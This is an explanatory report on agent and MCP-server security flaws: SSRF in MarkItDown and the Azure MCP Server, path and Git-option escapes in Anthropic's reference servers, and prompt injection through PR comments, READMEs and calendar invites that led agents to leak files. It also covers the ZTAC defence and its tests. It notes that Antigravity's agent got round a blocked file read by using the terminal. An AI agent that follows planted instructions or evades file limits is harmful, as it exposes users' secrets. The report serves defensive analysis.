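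Microsoft has not treated either behaviour as a vulnerability. OX Security reported the file access on 8 December 2025, and Microsoft replied that it was "working as designed". Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways for Cloud* quotes a Microsoft spokesperson who saw no significant risk to customers in BlueRock's scenario because it "requires a user to deliberately employ the feature" in an unintended way. The only remedy in Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* is to restrict the server to connections from its own machine, which is already the default.

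### An identity token sent to the attacker

The Azure MCP Server lets agents work with resources in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. It can use a managed identity, an account that Azure assigns to a program so that nobody has to store a password for it. The server gets a token for this identity and attaches it to its requests.

The affected Azure MCP Server tools expect an argument that identifies an Azure resource. If a caller can supply a web address instead, the server may send its request there with its token attached. Blueinfy's *SSRF in Azure MCP Server Tools* (2026) describes how an attacker can direct the request to their own server, then use the token to act as the Azure MCP Server and reach storage accounts, virtual machines or databases.

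The attacker here wants the request itself, which carries the Azure server's token to an external address, whereas the attacker in the MarkItDown case wants the response from an internal address. Blocking internal addresses would therefore not protect the Azure server, which should instead send its token only to Azure's own hosts.

Microsoft published an advisory on CVE-2026-26118 on 10 March 2026 and rated the flaw important, according to the copy in GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2026-26118* (2026). Kodem Security's *CVE-2026-26118* lists 1.0.2 and 2.0.0-beta.17 among the fixed versions. STAR Labs' *Azure MCP Server* (2026) gives a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and records no exploitation.

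The official description in MITRE's *CVE-2026-26118* refers to "an authorized attacker", meaning someone who already has some access. An employee who is allowed to use a shared agent but not the databases behind it would fit. The agent would then be a confused deputy even under the narrow definition in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, because it has a permission that the employee lacks. The description doesn't mention planted text, though text planted in an email could presumably have led an authorised user's agent to supply the same argument.

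Some servers attach the caller's credential instead of their own, which Bishop Fox calls token passthrough. The server accepts a token from the client without checking which service it was meant for, and forwards it to another service. Bishop Fox recommends that the server use its own credential or exchange the caller's token for a narrower one. That would avoid sending the user's original token to the wrong service, but the Azure flaw shows that the server also needs to restrict where it sends its own credential.

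### Attached credentials at the right address

Restricting the destination doesn't help when the attacker wants something from the service the credential is for. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) reports such a case in another Microsoft server, which connects agents to Azure DevOps. Programmers use Azure DevOps to store code and review proposed changes, called pull requests. The agent has the permissions of whoever uses it.

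The security company Manifold Security demonstrated the attack in July 2026:

1. A contributor to one project opens an ordinary-looking pull request. Its description contains a comment that the website doesn't display.
2. A reviewer asks an agent to examine the change, and the server gives the agent the full description, hidden comment included.
3. The agent follows the comment. It starts an automated job in a different project and reads a confidential wiki page that the contributor may not open.
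4. The agent posts the page as a comment on the pull request, where the contributor can read it.

Every request went to Azure DevOps, and the reviewer had permission to make each one. The attack works only if the reviewer has more access than the contributor, which Manifold considers normal, and the agent can run tools without asking for approval. Manifold reproduced it with Copilot CLI and Claude Code.

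As a partial defence, Microsoft's server already put delimiters around wiki pages and build logs to mark them as untrusted, but the tool that returns a pull request didn't. The Hacker News found that the code still lacked these delimiters on 21 July. Adding them would probably be a modest improvement. Delimiters alone had no effect in the eBay experiment, although that experiment used a much weaker model.

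| Case | What the attacker chooses | What the host lends | A check that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| MarkItDown, internal page | An internal web address | Network position | Refuse internal addresses |
| MarkItDown, local file | A file path | Support for file URIs, and the account's file permissions | Refuse file URIs, or allow one directory |
| Azure MCP Server | An external web address | An identity token | Send the token only to Azure |
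| Azure DevOps MCP server | A project and a wiki page | The reviewer's credential | Limit the agent to the project under review |

Only the last check depends on what the user asked for.

### Browsers that run the pages they open

Many AI products fetch pages with a full browser on their own servers, since some pages show nothing useful until their code has run. Once the browser has opened a page, that code can send further requests that the model didn't choose from the same network position, so the argument of the tool call is a less reliable guide to what will happen.

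In *AI Web Crawler Security White Paper*, Li and Wang (2026) of Tencent's Xuanwu Lab describe tests on several such products. In some, the researchers could run their own code on the server, outside the browser's sandbox. They say the affected products serve more than a billion users, and describe four cases without naming the products.

In the first, an AI search product let its browser open only sites on an allowlist. One of these was a large search site that routes its links through a redirect. The researchers submitted an address on that site that redirected to their own server. The product checked only the first address, so the browser opened the hostile page. The browser was an old version of Chrome with the sandbox off, and a publicly known flaw, combined with a second bypass, gave the researchers control of the server it ran on.

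The second case combined three features of one product. The researchers asked an "AI reading" feature to analyse a hostile page, and the response included the page's code. They used a sharing feature to publish the response on the product's site, then asked for a screenshot of the shared page. The screenshot feature had an allowlist too, but the list included the product's own site, so the feature's browser ran the hostile code. The sandbox was on this time and blocked access to files, but the researchers could still reach the cloud metadata service through SSRF.

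Another product removed script tags from pages before its browser loaded them. The researchers instead put their code in an image's error handler, which runs when the image fails to load. The filter missed it, and they again took control of the server.

In the remaining case, an AI search product refused to open the researchers' test address. They left their server running, and three days later the product visited it. A separate, undocumented indexing system had collected addresses from users' past queries and fetched them when idle. It used an old browser with no sandbox.

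Only the screenshot attack relied on network position the way the MarkItDown attack did. In the other three, the researchers gained control of the host and access to whatever its account could use. Because the products are unnamed, outsiders can't tell whether their developers have fixed them.

Li and Wang propose removing browser features that a server doesn't need and restricting which files the browser can open and which programs it can start. These measures would have made the three takeovers harder or less useful to the attacker. The screenshot case mainly needed better separation from the internal network, and Li and Wang list poor separation among the common weaknesses.

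### How many servers are exposed

BlueRock analysed more than 7,000 MCP servers and said over 36.7% were likely exposed to the same kind of SSRF as MarkItDown. The Hacker News repeats the figure without explaining the test behind it. Petri says the research found "similar unbounded network fetch behavior" in many servers. This suggests that BlueRock counted servers that fetch addresses without restriction, rather than servers it had successfully attacked.

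That reasonably measures how often developers leave out the check, but not how many servers an attacker could exploit. A server may have no internal services within reach, or its operator may have restricted its network access. Bishop Fox's heading for the case, "Systemic SSRF Across 2,500 MCP Servers", omits "likely" and presents the estimate as a count of flaws.

TrendAI examined 9,695 servers and found security issues of any type, including SSRF, in 2,259 (23%). This is well below the share BlueRock found for SSRF alone, so the two companies must have used different samples or different standards for what counts as an issue.

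Automated surveys also produce many false alarms. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities in 19,000 servers, and a second agent reduced these to just over 15,000. Trend Micro gave a random sample of 2,287 to a third agent, which accepted only 438, or 19%, before any human review. *Rethinking MCP Security* could start only 57.7% of the servers it collected, so a count based on published code may include many servers that nobody runs.

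In May 2026, independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin argued that the flaw was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code would all produce it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that Mohiuddin has since found it in servers from Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. All five have fixed it. Mohiuddin says five US federal servers still have unresolved findings, including one for veterans' claims. He was looking for this flaw, so his results don't show how common it is, but they show that large organisations with security teams make the same mistake.

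### The dispute over who should check

Microsoft holds whoever installs MarkItDown responsible for deciding what it may access. The documentation says the MCP server is meant for "local trusted agents" and warns, "DO NOT bind the server to other interfaces" without understanding the security implications. Microsoft seems to have added the statement about trusted agents fairly recently, since an August 2025 copy in Nacos' *MarkItDown MCP Server* begins directly with what the package does. The documentation for the underlying library, reproduced in TypingMind's *Markitdown*, warns that MarkItDown reads files with the privileges of its process and advises developers to sanitise its inputs in untrusted environments.

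There's a good case for this, since converting local files is one of the tool's main uses and its developers can't know which folders or internal sites a particular user needs. People don't generally consider it a flaw that a file-copying program can copy any file its user is allowed to read. Microsoft also has a fair answer to OX Security, which presents the problem as an attack by a malicious program on the same computer. Such a program could usually open the user's files without MarkItDown, unless a sandbox or a separate account restricted it.

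Other developers have given similar answers. The team behind Archon OS dismissed a report because the product was "meant to just be a local app right now", according to OX Security's *MCP Security Alert*. When OX Security criticised a different part of MCP, the way programs start local servers, Anthropic also said the behaviour was expected. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution, but still held developers responsible for securing the code.

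But Microsoft's replies don't address planted text. Accepting only local connections keeps out strangers' computers, but Mara's agent is local and, even if it is trusted software, can pass on an untrusted URI from a stranger's email. This can happen when Mara uses the feature normally. Microsoft also told OX Security that MarkItDown never has more permissions than the user who starts it. That is true, but the email's sender, who has none of those permissions, benefits from them.

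The advice to sanitise inputs also applies to Microsoft, whose MCP server calls the MarkItDown library and passes on the agent's URI without restricting it. As with Hardy's compiler, code that was reasonable when a programmer chose each file became risky when Microsoft connected it to a model.

The opposing view is that a tool should treat a model's arguments as untrusted input, like text from a web form. Security databases have applied this standard to a very similar converter, mcp-markdownify-server. GCVE (2025) lists its unrestricted fetching as a vulnerability, CVE-2025-5276, in versions before 1.0.0. According to the record, an attacker can write a prompt that, once the agent's software reads it, causes the tools to send requests. Snyk's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package, versions* demonstrates the attack with a prompt hidden in a web page.

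In an advisory on auth-fetch-mcp, another fetching server, GitLab describes the route of attack as "any content reaching the model that prompts a fetch tool call". By this standard, MarkItDown also has a vulnerability. Whether such behaviour receives a CVE number evidently depends partly on who maintains the software and who reviews the report.

The two sides are partly talking about different checks. Only the tool, or the network around it, can check which address a request finally reaches, so it would be sensible for the tool to refuse internal addresses and local files unless the person installing it allows them. The agent's software could then decide whether a permitted request belongs to the task, since only it has access to what the user asked for and where the URI came from. Having to name a folder once during installation would be a small inconvenience for MarkItDown's users.

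A server described as "local" may still be reachable from other machines. The popular server mcp-atlassian, which connects agents to Atlassian's workplace software, accepted connections from the whole local network by default and required no login, according to Bishop Fox. Anyone on that network could redirect the server's requests by changing a header, which a check on the tool's arguments would have missed. Pluto Security's *MCPwnfluence* reports that version 0.17.0 fixed this with protections against SSRF, including an optional domain allowlist.

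### Checks that look at the wrong address

A domain name that looks public may lead to an internal address, since its owner decides where it points. The tool therefore has to look up the name and check the resulting numeric address. According to Bishop Fox, it must also repeat the check after every redirect, which the AI search product in Li and Wang's first case did not do.

Even then, the owner of a domain can use DNS rebinding, which means giving a harmless address when the tool checks and an internal one when it connects. Google's fix for its MCP Toolbox for Databases server includes a guard against this, along with lists of allowed and blocked addresses. The earlier versions, 0.3.0 to 1.4.0, neither checked the numeric address nor restricted redirects.

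A developer can also protect one tool and overlook a similar one. Mohiuddin found that JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documentation, and only one compared the domain with an allowlist. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched the caller's URL.

Some checks fail because the same address can be written in several forms. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Auth-Fetch-Mcp package* (2026), the protection in version 3.0.1 of auth-fetch-mcp missed one form of the loopback address, which a computer uses to refer to itself. The software converted the address to an equivalent form before the check, but the check looked for the original form. In December 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) listed an SSRF flaw in the two mcp-fetch-server functions that validate URLs and numeric addresses. Version 1.2.0 fixes the flaw.

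Bishop Fox suggests running the fetch tool in a container with no network route to internal services, so that a request to one of them fails however the attacker writes the address. This would protect a MarkItDown server that only needs to read public web pages, but it wouldn't have kept the Azure server's token safe, because the server sent it to an ordinary address on the public internet.

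## File and Git servers whose path checks failed

MarkItDown opens any file its account can read. Other tools accept only file paths inside directories the user has permitted, but this restriction helps only if their code checks paths correctly. Anthropic maintains a collection of reference MCP servers, which other developers use and learn from. In 2025, security researchers found serious flaws in two of them, one for ordinary files and one for Git, a program that records versions of a project's files. Anthropic has since fixed these flaws.

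### A directory with a similar name

The Filesystem server lets an agent list, read and write files. Whoever installs it specifies the permitted directories. Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate reported two flaws in how the server enforced this restriction. In one of them, which Beber explains in *EscapeRoute*, the server only checked whether a requested path began with the text of a permitted directory's path (CVE-2025-53110).

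Suppose Mara installs the server and permits /home/mara/reports. Her home directory also contains a separate directory called /home/mara/reports-salaries.

| Requested path | Begins with /home/mara/reports? | Faulty check | Correct check |
|---|---|---|---|
| /home/mara/reports/q3.txt | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| /home/mara/reports-salaries/march.csv | Yes | Allowed, wrongly | Refused |
| /home/mara/letters/bank.txt | No | Refused | Refused |

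The salary file passes because the check ignores where a directory's name ends. A correct check allows a path p in a directory D only if

p = D, or p begins with D + "/".

The salary file's path has a hyphen where this rule requires a slash. The code must also resolve any ".." (parent directory) steps before it compares paths. Otherwise /home/mara/reports/../letters/bank.txt would pass, although it leads to Mara's letters. The Filesystem server already did this correctly.

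The flaw exposed only neighbouring directories whose names began with the allowed directory's name, but people often choose such names for backups or private copies of a project. It was also easy to find. In Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*, Rehberger describes noticing the same mistake during a quick review of the public source code. Python developers can now avoid writing the comparison themselves by using a function documented in Model Context Protocol's *path_security*, which joins a path to a base directory and raises an error if the result lies outside it.

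### A link that leads outside

A symbolic link is a file that contains the path of another file or directory. When a program opens the link, the operating system normally opens that other file or directory instead. A link inside Mara's reports directory can therefore point to anything on the disk, even though the link's own path looks harmless.

The Filesystem server did check for this, but it handled the resulting error wrongly (CVE-2025-53109). For a link in a permitted directory that led to a file outside, the code worked as follows:

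1. It compared the link's own path with the permitted directories and found it acceptable.
2. It followed the link, found that the real file was outside, and raised an error.
3. The same function caught that error and treated it as a sign that the file didn't exist yet. An agent that saves a new file has no existing file to check, so in that case the function checks the directory that will contain it.
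4. It checked the directory that contained the link, found it acceptable, and approved the link's path.
5. The server opened that path, and the operating system followed the link to the file outside.

Beber attributes the flaw to code that checks the link's directory instead of its target's. The obvious repair, using the fallback only when the file is really missing, would not have stopped his most serious example. In that case, the link pointed to a file that didn't exist yet, in a directory whose contents macOS reads at login. Writing through the link created the file, and macOS ran the command it contained at the next login. To prevent this, a server also has to check where a link leads when the target doesn't exist yet, or refuse to write through links at all.

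In his demonstration, Beber played a user with few privileges on a shared computer, where Claude was running for a more privileged user. He created the link himself and then typed requests to Claude, rather than planting text for it to read. That is a confused deputy even by the narrow definition, because the person making the request could not open the file himself. Text in an email could presumably have exploited the prefix flaw too, since that flaw requires only a path. The link flaw also requires a link on the disk, and none of the server functions Beber describes creates one.

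An attacker can do that by sending a project that already contains the link. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, cites a case from July 2026 in which six coding assistants wrote to a project file that was really a link to a file in the user's home directory. The assistants asked for approval, but they showed the user only the name of the link. Commey notes that researchers disclosed some of the cited incidents before developers had fixed them.

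Beber reported both Filesystem flaws on 30 March 2025, and Anthropic released the repair on 1 July. The published records differ slightly on the repaired versions. In OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) covers the prefix flaw and *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025) covers the link flaw. Both list 0.6.3 and 2025.7.1 as repaired, while OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) lists 0.6.4 and 2025.7.1. Because all three list 2025.7.1, it is the safer minimum version for users. The two GHSA advisories give each flaw a severity of 7.3 out of 10, but Beber considers the link flaw more serious because it gave access to the whole disk.

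### Git commands that left the repository

A Git repository is a directory in which Git tracks files and their history. Anthropic's Git server lets an agent inspect and change repositories, and its --repository option is supposed to restrict it to one. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that the security company Cyata had found three flaws in the server.

The simplest flaw was that the Git server did not enforce its repository restriction. Each tool call includes an argument that specifies a repository, but according to Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, the code never compared this argument with the configured repository. An agent could therefore work on any repository that the server's account could open.

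A second tool, git_init, turned any directory into a new repository. This does little harm by itself, but it let Git's other tools work on directories unrelated to programming. In Cyata's example, an agent could turn the directory where a user keeps login keys into a repository, then use Git to read the keys into its context. Cyata also removed a file from a directory by recording it in one version of the repository and then switching to a version without it.

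The remaining flaw was in git_diff, which compares versions, and git_checkout, which switches between them. Both tools expect the name of a version, but the server passed whatever it received directly to Git, which treats text that begins with a hyphen as an option. One option for comparing versions saves the result to a file the caller chooses. If there are no differences, the result is empty, and Git erases the file's contents.

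This is almost exactly what happened to Hardy's compiler.

| Flaw | What the server failed to check | Repair | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68145 | Whether the requested repository was the permitted one | Follow links in both paths, then compare them | 2025.12.18 |
| CVE-2025-68143 | Where git_init created a repository | Remove the tool | 2025.9.25 |
| CVE-2025-68144 | Whether a version's name was really an option | Refuse a leading hyphen and confirm that the version exists | 2025.12.18 |

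The table's information on repairs comes from GitLab for the ignored restriction and from two entries in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), *CVE-2025-68143 Detail* for git_init and *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* (2025) for the options. NVD lists 2025.12.17 as the repaired version for the options, but it wrote the entry before the release and tells users to update "when it is released". GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* and Cyata both list 2025.12.18.

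NVD gives the options flaw a severity score of 6.3, while The Hacker News gives it 6.4 and assigns 6.3 to the ignored restriction. The Hacker News probably swapped the two scores.

Cyata first reported the ignored restriction and git_init on 24 June 2025. Anthropic marked the report as merely informative the next day. After Cyata sent a second report showing that an attacker could overwrite files and run code, Anthropic reopened the case in July and accepted it in September.

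### How a README supplies the arguments

Cyata points out that an attacker can exploit these flaws by planting text, for example in an issue report or a README, the introductory text that accompanies most software projects.

Suppose a programmer at Mara's company asks an agent to explain what has changed in a supplier's project. The agent reads in the README that the changes make sense only when compared with another repository, at a path that belongs to one of the company's confidential projects. If the model accepts this claim, it calls the Git tool with that path, and the old server opens the repository. The README could supply the overwriting option in the same way, as a version name.

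The attacker has to know or guess a path on someone else's computer. This is harder for a confidential project than for login keys, which most people keep in a standard place. The old flaws, as Cyata acknowledges, only brought a file's contents into the model's context, so an attacker needed a further step to receive them.

Running code required a file-writing tool as well as the Git server. This could be Anthropic's own Filesystem server or a tool built into a code editor. Git's settings for a repository can specify a command to run whenever somebody adds a file of a certain type. Cyata created a repository with git_init, used the file-writing tool to put such a command in the repository's settings, and then had the Git server add a file. Cyata says its findings worked "on any configuration out of the box", which seems right for reading and overwriting files but not for running code.

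The Git server never offered a tool for running commands, and the Filesystem server can't run them either. Removing git_init prevents agents from creating new repositories for the attack. The attack would presumably still work in an existing repository if the agent is allowed to write to its settings. Cyata advises users to check which servers they run together, even after updating.

### Similar mistakes after the repairs

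Anthropic soon had to fix the Git server again. According to GitLab, the tool that adds files to a repository accepted paths containing `../`, which leads to the parent directory, so an agent could add a file from outside the repository and later publish it with the rest of the project. The server had relied on a library that didn't check for such paths. Version 2026.1.14 fixed the flaw by passing the request to Git itself, which rejects them.

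VulnCheck's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* describes the same mistake with options in a different Git server, where three tools accepted text beginning with a hyphen, including the option that writes to a file. OSV's *CVE-2026-85626* (2026) dates the record to 4 September 2026, more than eight months after Anthropic's repair. VulnCheck lists versions up to 2.15.3 as affected, and it isn't clear whether a later version fixes the flaw.

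VulnCheck rates this flaw 8.7, compared with 6.3 for almost the same mistake in Anthropic's server. The detailed ratings show that the lower score rests on two assumptions VulnCheck did not make: that a user has to take part, and that the overwritten files count as damage to a different system.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex had a related problem. Its allowlist classed a Git command as read-only based on the command's name, even though the options determined what the command did. In an attack that Commey describes, the agent ran the command with an option that made it write to the repository's settings, and the next routine comparison ran a program that those settings specified.

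### A permitted path that the task doesn't need

Correct code can prevent all the escapes described so far. It cannot prevent an agent from opening the wrong file inside a permitted directory.

Suppose Mara's reports directory contains a quarterly report from the printer supplier and a spreadsheet of staff bonuses. She asks an agent to summarize the report, which contains an instruction to open the spreadsheet "for context". The spreadsheet's path begins with the permitted directory and a slash, and no symbolic link is involved. The server opens the file, which is correct because Mara could have asked about the bonuses herself. A boundary check uses only the directory and the path, which don't show whether she wanted the file opened.

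No one would give this a CVE number, since the server works as documented. Mara could reduce the risk by keeping each task's files in a separate directory and allowing only one directory at a time. But she would have to change the configuration whenever she started a new task, which most people probably wouldn't do.

Writing files can also be dangerous, even inside the project, because code editors and Git run commands they find in certain project files. If an agent writes such a file, the command runs later with all of the programmer's permissions, outside any sandbox that confined the agent.

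### The gap between the check and the opening

Even a correct boundary check can fail if the program checks a path and then uses that path to open the file. The file system can change between the two steps, so the path may lead to a different file from the one that was checked.

Suppose a server checks reports/drafts/q3.txt and finds an ordinary file in an ordinary directory. Before the server opens the file, another program replaces the drafts directory with a link to Mara's private letters. The server then opens the same path, follows the link, and reads whatever file has that name among the letters. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, and Commey cites work on it from 1996.

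The attacker needs something on the machine to make the replacement at the right moment. A stranger who emails Mara can't easily arrange that if her assistant has only a file-reading tool. Coding agents are much more exposed because they can run programs, and a program can keep running in the background while the agent makes its next request.

The remedy is to check the file itself instead of its name. On Unix systems, every file has an identifying number, called an inode number, that doesn't depend on its name. Once a program has opened a file, it holds a reference to that file, and moving or renaming the file doesn't change the reference. Hardy's capabilities have the same advantage.

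### Binding access to the object

Daniel Commey's paper, from October 2026, describes Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), a system for coding agents. ZTAC is designed on the assumption that planted text has already given the attacker control of everything the agent does. The agent runs in a sandbox where it can't open the project's files, use the network or start programs. It has to ask a separate program, the broker, to do these things.

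When the agent asks to read a file, the broker handles the request as follows:

1. It follows any links in the path, just as the operating system would, and refuses the request if the real file is outside the project.
2. It records the file's identity number.
3. It applies its rules to the file's real path, not the path the agent supplied. If a file called config.txt is a link to .env, where programmers often keep passwords, the rules for .env apply.
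4. If a rule requires approval, it asks a person and shows the real name.
5. It opens the project directory and moves down one directory at a time, refusing any link on the way.
6. It compares the identity number of the file it has reached with the recorded one, and stops if they differ.

The broker writes a file by creating a temporary file and moving it into place. If the destination is a link, the new file replaces it, so the write can't follow the link as it did in Beber's attack.

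A file can also have two ordinary names, called hard links, neither of which points to the other. Following symbolic links doesn't reveal the second name, so the broker asks for approval before reading any file that has more than one name.

The agent can ask the broker to run programs such as Git. The broker runs these programs in their own sandbox, which it builds from the same rules, and they can't start other programs. The broker also refuses Git options that write files or select another repository. It has to recognise abbreviations of these options too, because Git accepts any unambiguous abbreviation.

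### What the tests found

Commey tested the system with 74 scripted attacks, ten of which reproduced incidents that researchers disclosed in 2025 and 2026. He checked whether each attack had achieved its goal, for example by looking for a secret in the receiving server's log. He compared ZTAC with simpler defences, including an allowlist combined with a sandbox for the commands an agent runs, similar to what current coding agents use.

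| Defence | File attacks that succeeded (of 15) | All attacks that succeeded (of 74) | All attacks held for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 74 | 0 |
| Allowlist | 11 | 66 | 0 |
| Allowlist and command sandbox | 7 | 56 | 0 |
| ZTAC without the agent's sandbox | 0 | 12 | 13 |
| ZTAC | 0 | 2 | 14 |

Seven file attacks got past the ordinary command sandbox. Three used links to leave the project, and ZTAC blocked them outright. The other four read the .env file inside the project, either directly or under another name, and ZTAC held them for a person to decide.

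Both attacks that succeeded against ZTAC disguised a secret and sent it to a permitted server. Binding access to the object can't prevent this, because the agent was allowed to use the server.

Commey also tested the system with individual defences removed. Five more attacks succeeded without the step that applies rules to the real file, and 18 more succeeded without approvals. To test the gap between checking a path and opening it, he had a background program swap a directory for a link while the agent read through it. The swap succeeded in all ten trials when he removed both the step-by-step opening and the ban on starting further programs, but never when either was in place.

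The approval system had the same gap at first. In Commey's example, the agent asked to read cert.txt, a link to a harmless test certificate, and the reviewer agreed. The agent then pointed the link to .env and used the approval to read the passwords. In Commey's current version, each approval applies only to the particular file and works only once. He found eight flaws in his own system while building the tests, and seven involved a name that led to something unexpected.

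### Costs and limits

ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, such as editing files and running tests, but only four of seven longer workflows. It failed when a job started further programs, created an isolated Python environment, or used a Git shortcut that records changes nobody has reviewed. The simpler defences completed all the operations and workflows. ZTAC adds about 4 milliseconds to a request, which is negligible compared with a model's response time, but it increased Python's startup time from 8.0 to 26.4 milliseconds.

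The results are encouraging but preliminary. Commey designed both the defence and the attacks, tested them on one small Python project, and never connected an actual coding agent. He acknowledges that extending the tests kept revealing new ways to disguise a file. The prototype works only on macOS, and he expects a Linux version to be harder to build because the equivalent Linux mechanism can't exclude particular files from a directory the program is otherwise allowed to use.

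The protection against swaps also has an exception. ZTAC writes a file in two steps, which is safe only if nothing else changes the project between them. The broker prevents programs that the agent started from making such changes, but it doesn't prevent the programmer's own editor from doing so.

The broker's protection also depends on the person who approves the requests it holds. In the attack tests, the reviewer never approved a harmful request that the broker had held. In the tests of ordinary work, a simulated reviewer approved all eight requests without reading them. A real person who did the same could let through the 14 held attacks, raising the total from 2 to 16 of 74, which is still far fewer than the 56 that got past the allowlist and command sandbox.

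The broker's 26 default rules for files cover those likely to contain passwords or keys and those that other programs run. The agent can read a file without approval if the file has only one name and no rule covers it. Mara's bonus spreadsheet would normally be such a file, so if her agent followed an instruction in the supplier's report to open it, the broker would confirm that it had the right file and open it without asking her.

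## Agents that read a local file and then send it out

The printer supplier can learn the bonus amounts only if Mara's agent opens the bonus spreadsheet and also sends the contents somewhere he can see them. An agent with a web browser may be able to do both. In October 2025, security researchers at Zenity Labs reported that a calendar invitation could make one such agent read a private file and send out its contents.

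### An invitation to a job interview

The agent was Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Its built-in assistant can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms for the user. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes a test with two Google accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim, and a file of made-up credentials on the victim's computer. The attack went as follows:

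1. The attacker sent the victim an invitation to a job interview. The description began with ordinary details, followed by a long run of blank lines. Below these was text that imitated a button and Comet's own internal reminders. The researchers knew the format of the reminders because they had extracted Comet's system prompt.
2. The victim asked Comet to accept the meeting.
3. Comet read the whole description. The lower part claimed that the usual button was broken and that accepting the meeting involved opening links and files. Comet opened the attacker's website in the background, so the calendar stayed on the screen.
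4. A button on that site, supposedly for accepting the meeting, led to the victim's own disk. The site's instructions presented the search for a certain file as a treasure hunt. They were in Hebrew, which the researchers found made it easier to get past Comet's safeguards.
5. Comet went through the folders, found the file and read it.
6. Comet put the contents into a URL on the attacker's server and opened it.

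In one version of the attack, Comet warned the user only after the data had left, and in the version that ran entirely in the background, it gave no warning.

Zenity Labs calls the technique "intent collision", meaning that the agent merges the user's request and the planted instructions into a single plan. The researchers used their own accounts to refine the invitation until it worked reliably with many ordinary requests. They give no success rate, but note that a real attacker could prepare the same way and then need only one attempt against the victim.

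Zenity Labs reported the flaw on 22 October 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it on 4 December and released a fix on 23 January 2026, which stopped the agent from opening URLs that begin with "file:". Four days later, Zenity Labs found that the agent could still browse the disk if the URL began with the prefix that makes a browser show a page's source code. As in the Filesystem server, the check had missed another way of naming the same thing. Perplexity released a second fix on 11 February, and Zenity Labs confirmed two days later that it worked. An entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026), dates the disclosure to 3 March.

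Comet's code now prevents the agent from opening local files, whatever the model outputs, though the user can still open them. Perplexity also made the agent stricter about asking for confirmation before sensitive actions. Zenity Labs considers this second change useful but weaker than the block on local files.

### Two steps that were each allowed

Ordinary browsers also open both local files and web pages. This is reasonably safe because a website can't normally read a file open in another tab. Only the user can copy text from the file to the website. In Comet, the model reads the file and then writes the next URL, so it can copy the text too.

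Mara might well want both steps. She could ask Comet to open her notes for a trip and then look up train times.

| Task | Opens a local file | Opens a web page | Private text from the file reaches the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read Mara's trip notes | Yes | No | No |
| Find the library's opening hours | No | Yes | No |
| Read the notes, then look up trains | Yes | Yes | No, apart from perhaps a city and a date |
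| Zenity Labs' attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a rule p judges each call separately, so that a sequence of two calls is allowed whenever both calls are:

allowed(c₁, c₂) = p(c₁) ∧ p(c₂)

If p lets the agent open files and web pages, it also lets the agent do one after the other. A stricter p that inspects the URL in c₂ for private data can miss data that the agent has encoded, as in ShadowLeak, because it checks only the URL and not the file's contents. The rules in ChatGPT and Claude avoid this problem by blocking URLs that the model composed, although an attacker can still supply several ready-made URLs and learn something from which one the agent opens.

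Perplexity's fix blocks the agent from reading local files. This reliably protects them, but the agent can no longer do tasks such as reading Mara's notes. The fix doesn't affect what the agent can read on websites where the user is logged in, so it wouldn't by itself protect passwords that the agent can reach through the browser. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that Zenity Labs used another calendar invitation to take over an account with the password manager 1Password.

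### Antigravity: a limit on one tool

Google's coding tool Antigravity restricted which files its agent could read, but the restriction applied to only one of the agent's tools. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, from November 2025, describes a programmer who asks the agent to follow an integration guide found online. The guide contains instructions in tiny text to collect code and login credentials and send them to a web address.

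The credentials were in a file that the programmer had told Git to ignore, which is common practice. By default, Antigravity's file-reading tool blocks access to ignored files, and it blocked this one. The agent then printed the file with a terminal command, which the restriction didn't cover. According to Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, the model's reasoning shows that it turned to the terminal after its attempts with the file tools failed. Models may get better at finding such workarounds as they improve, so restrictions like this one could become less effective.

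The agent put the credentials into a URL and had Antigravity's browser open it. The browser had an allowlist, but by default it included a service where anyone can create an address and see the requests sent to it. The attack needed the browser feature to be switched on, but PromptArmor says it found three other leaks that worked without it.

One way to make the limit effective is to enforce it on the file itself, for every program the agent can start. Commey's broker does this by running commands in a sandbox built from the same rules. In Antigravity, however, an attacker didn't need the terminal for files that the reading tool would open. In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Rehberger had the agent read a file of secrets with one tool and send it out with another that fetches URLs, and neither tool required approval. He had reported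 the same problem in May 2025 to the makers of Windsurf, the code editor Google based Antigravity on.

Google said it already knew about such risks. Antigravity showed new users a warning about data exfiltration, and Google published a list of known issues. Willison (2025) reports in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* that the list included data theft and code execution through planted text, and that Google said it was working on fixes. Under the rules Google (2023) had already set for reports about its AI products, known issues don't qualify for a reward. PromptArmor therefore published its findings without first reporting them privately to Google.

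Warning users is better than not warning them, but PromptArmor doubts they can act on the warning. Antigravity encourages users to run several agents at once without watching each one, and its recommended settings let the agent decide when to ask for a review.

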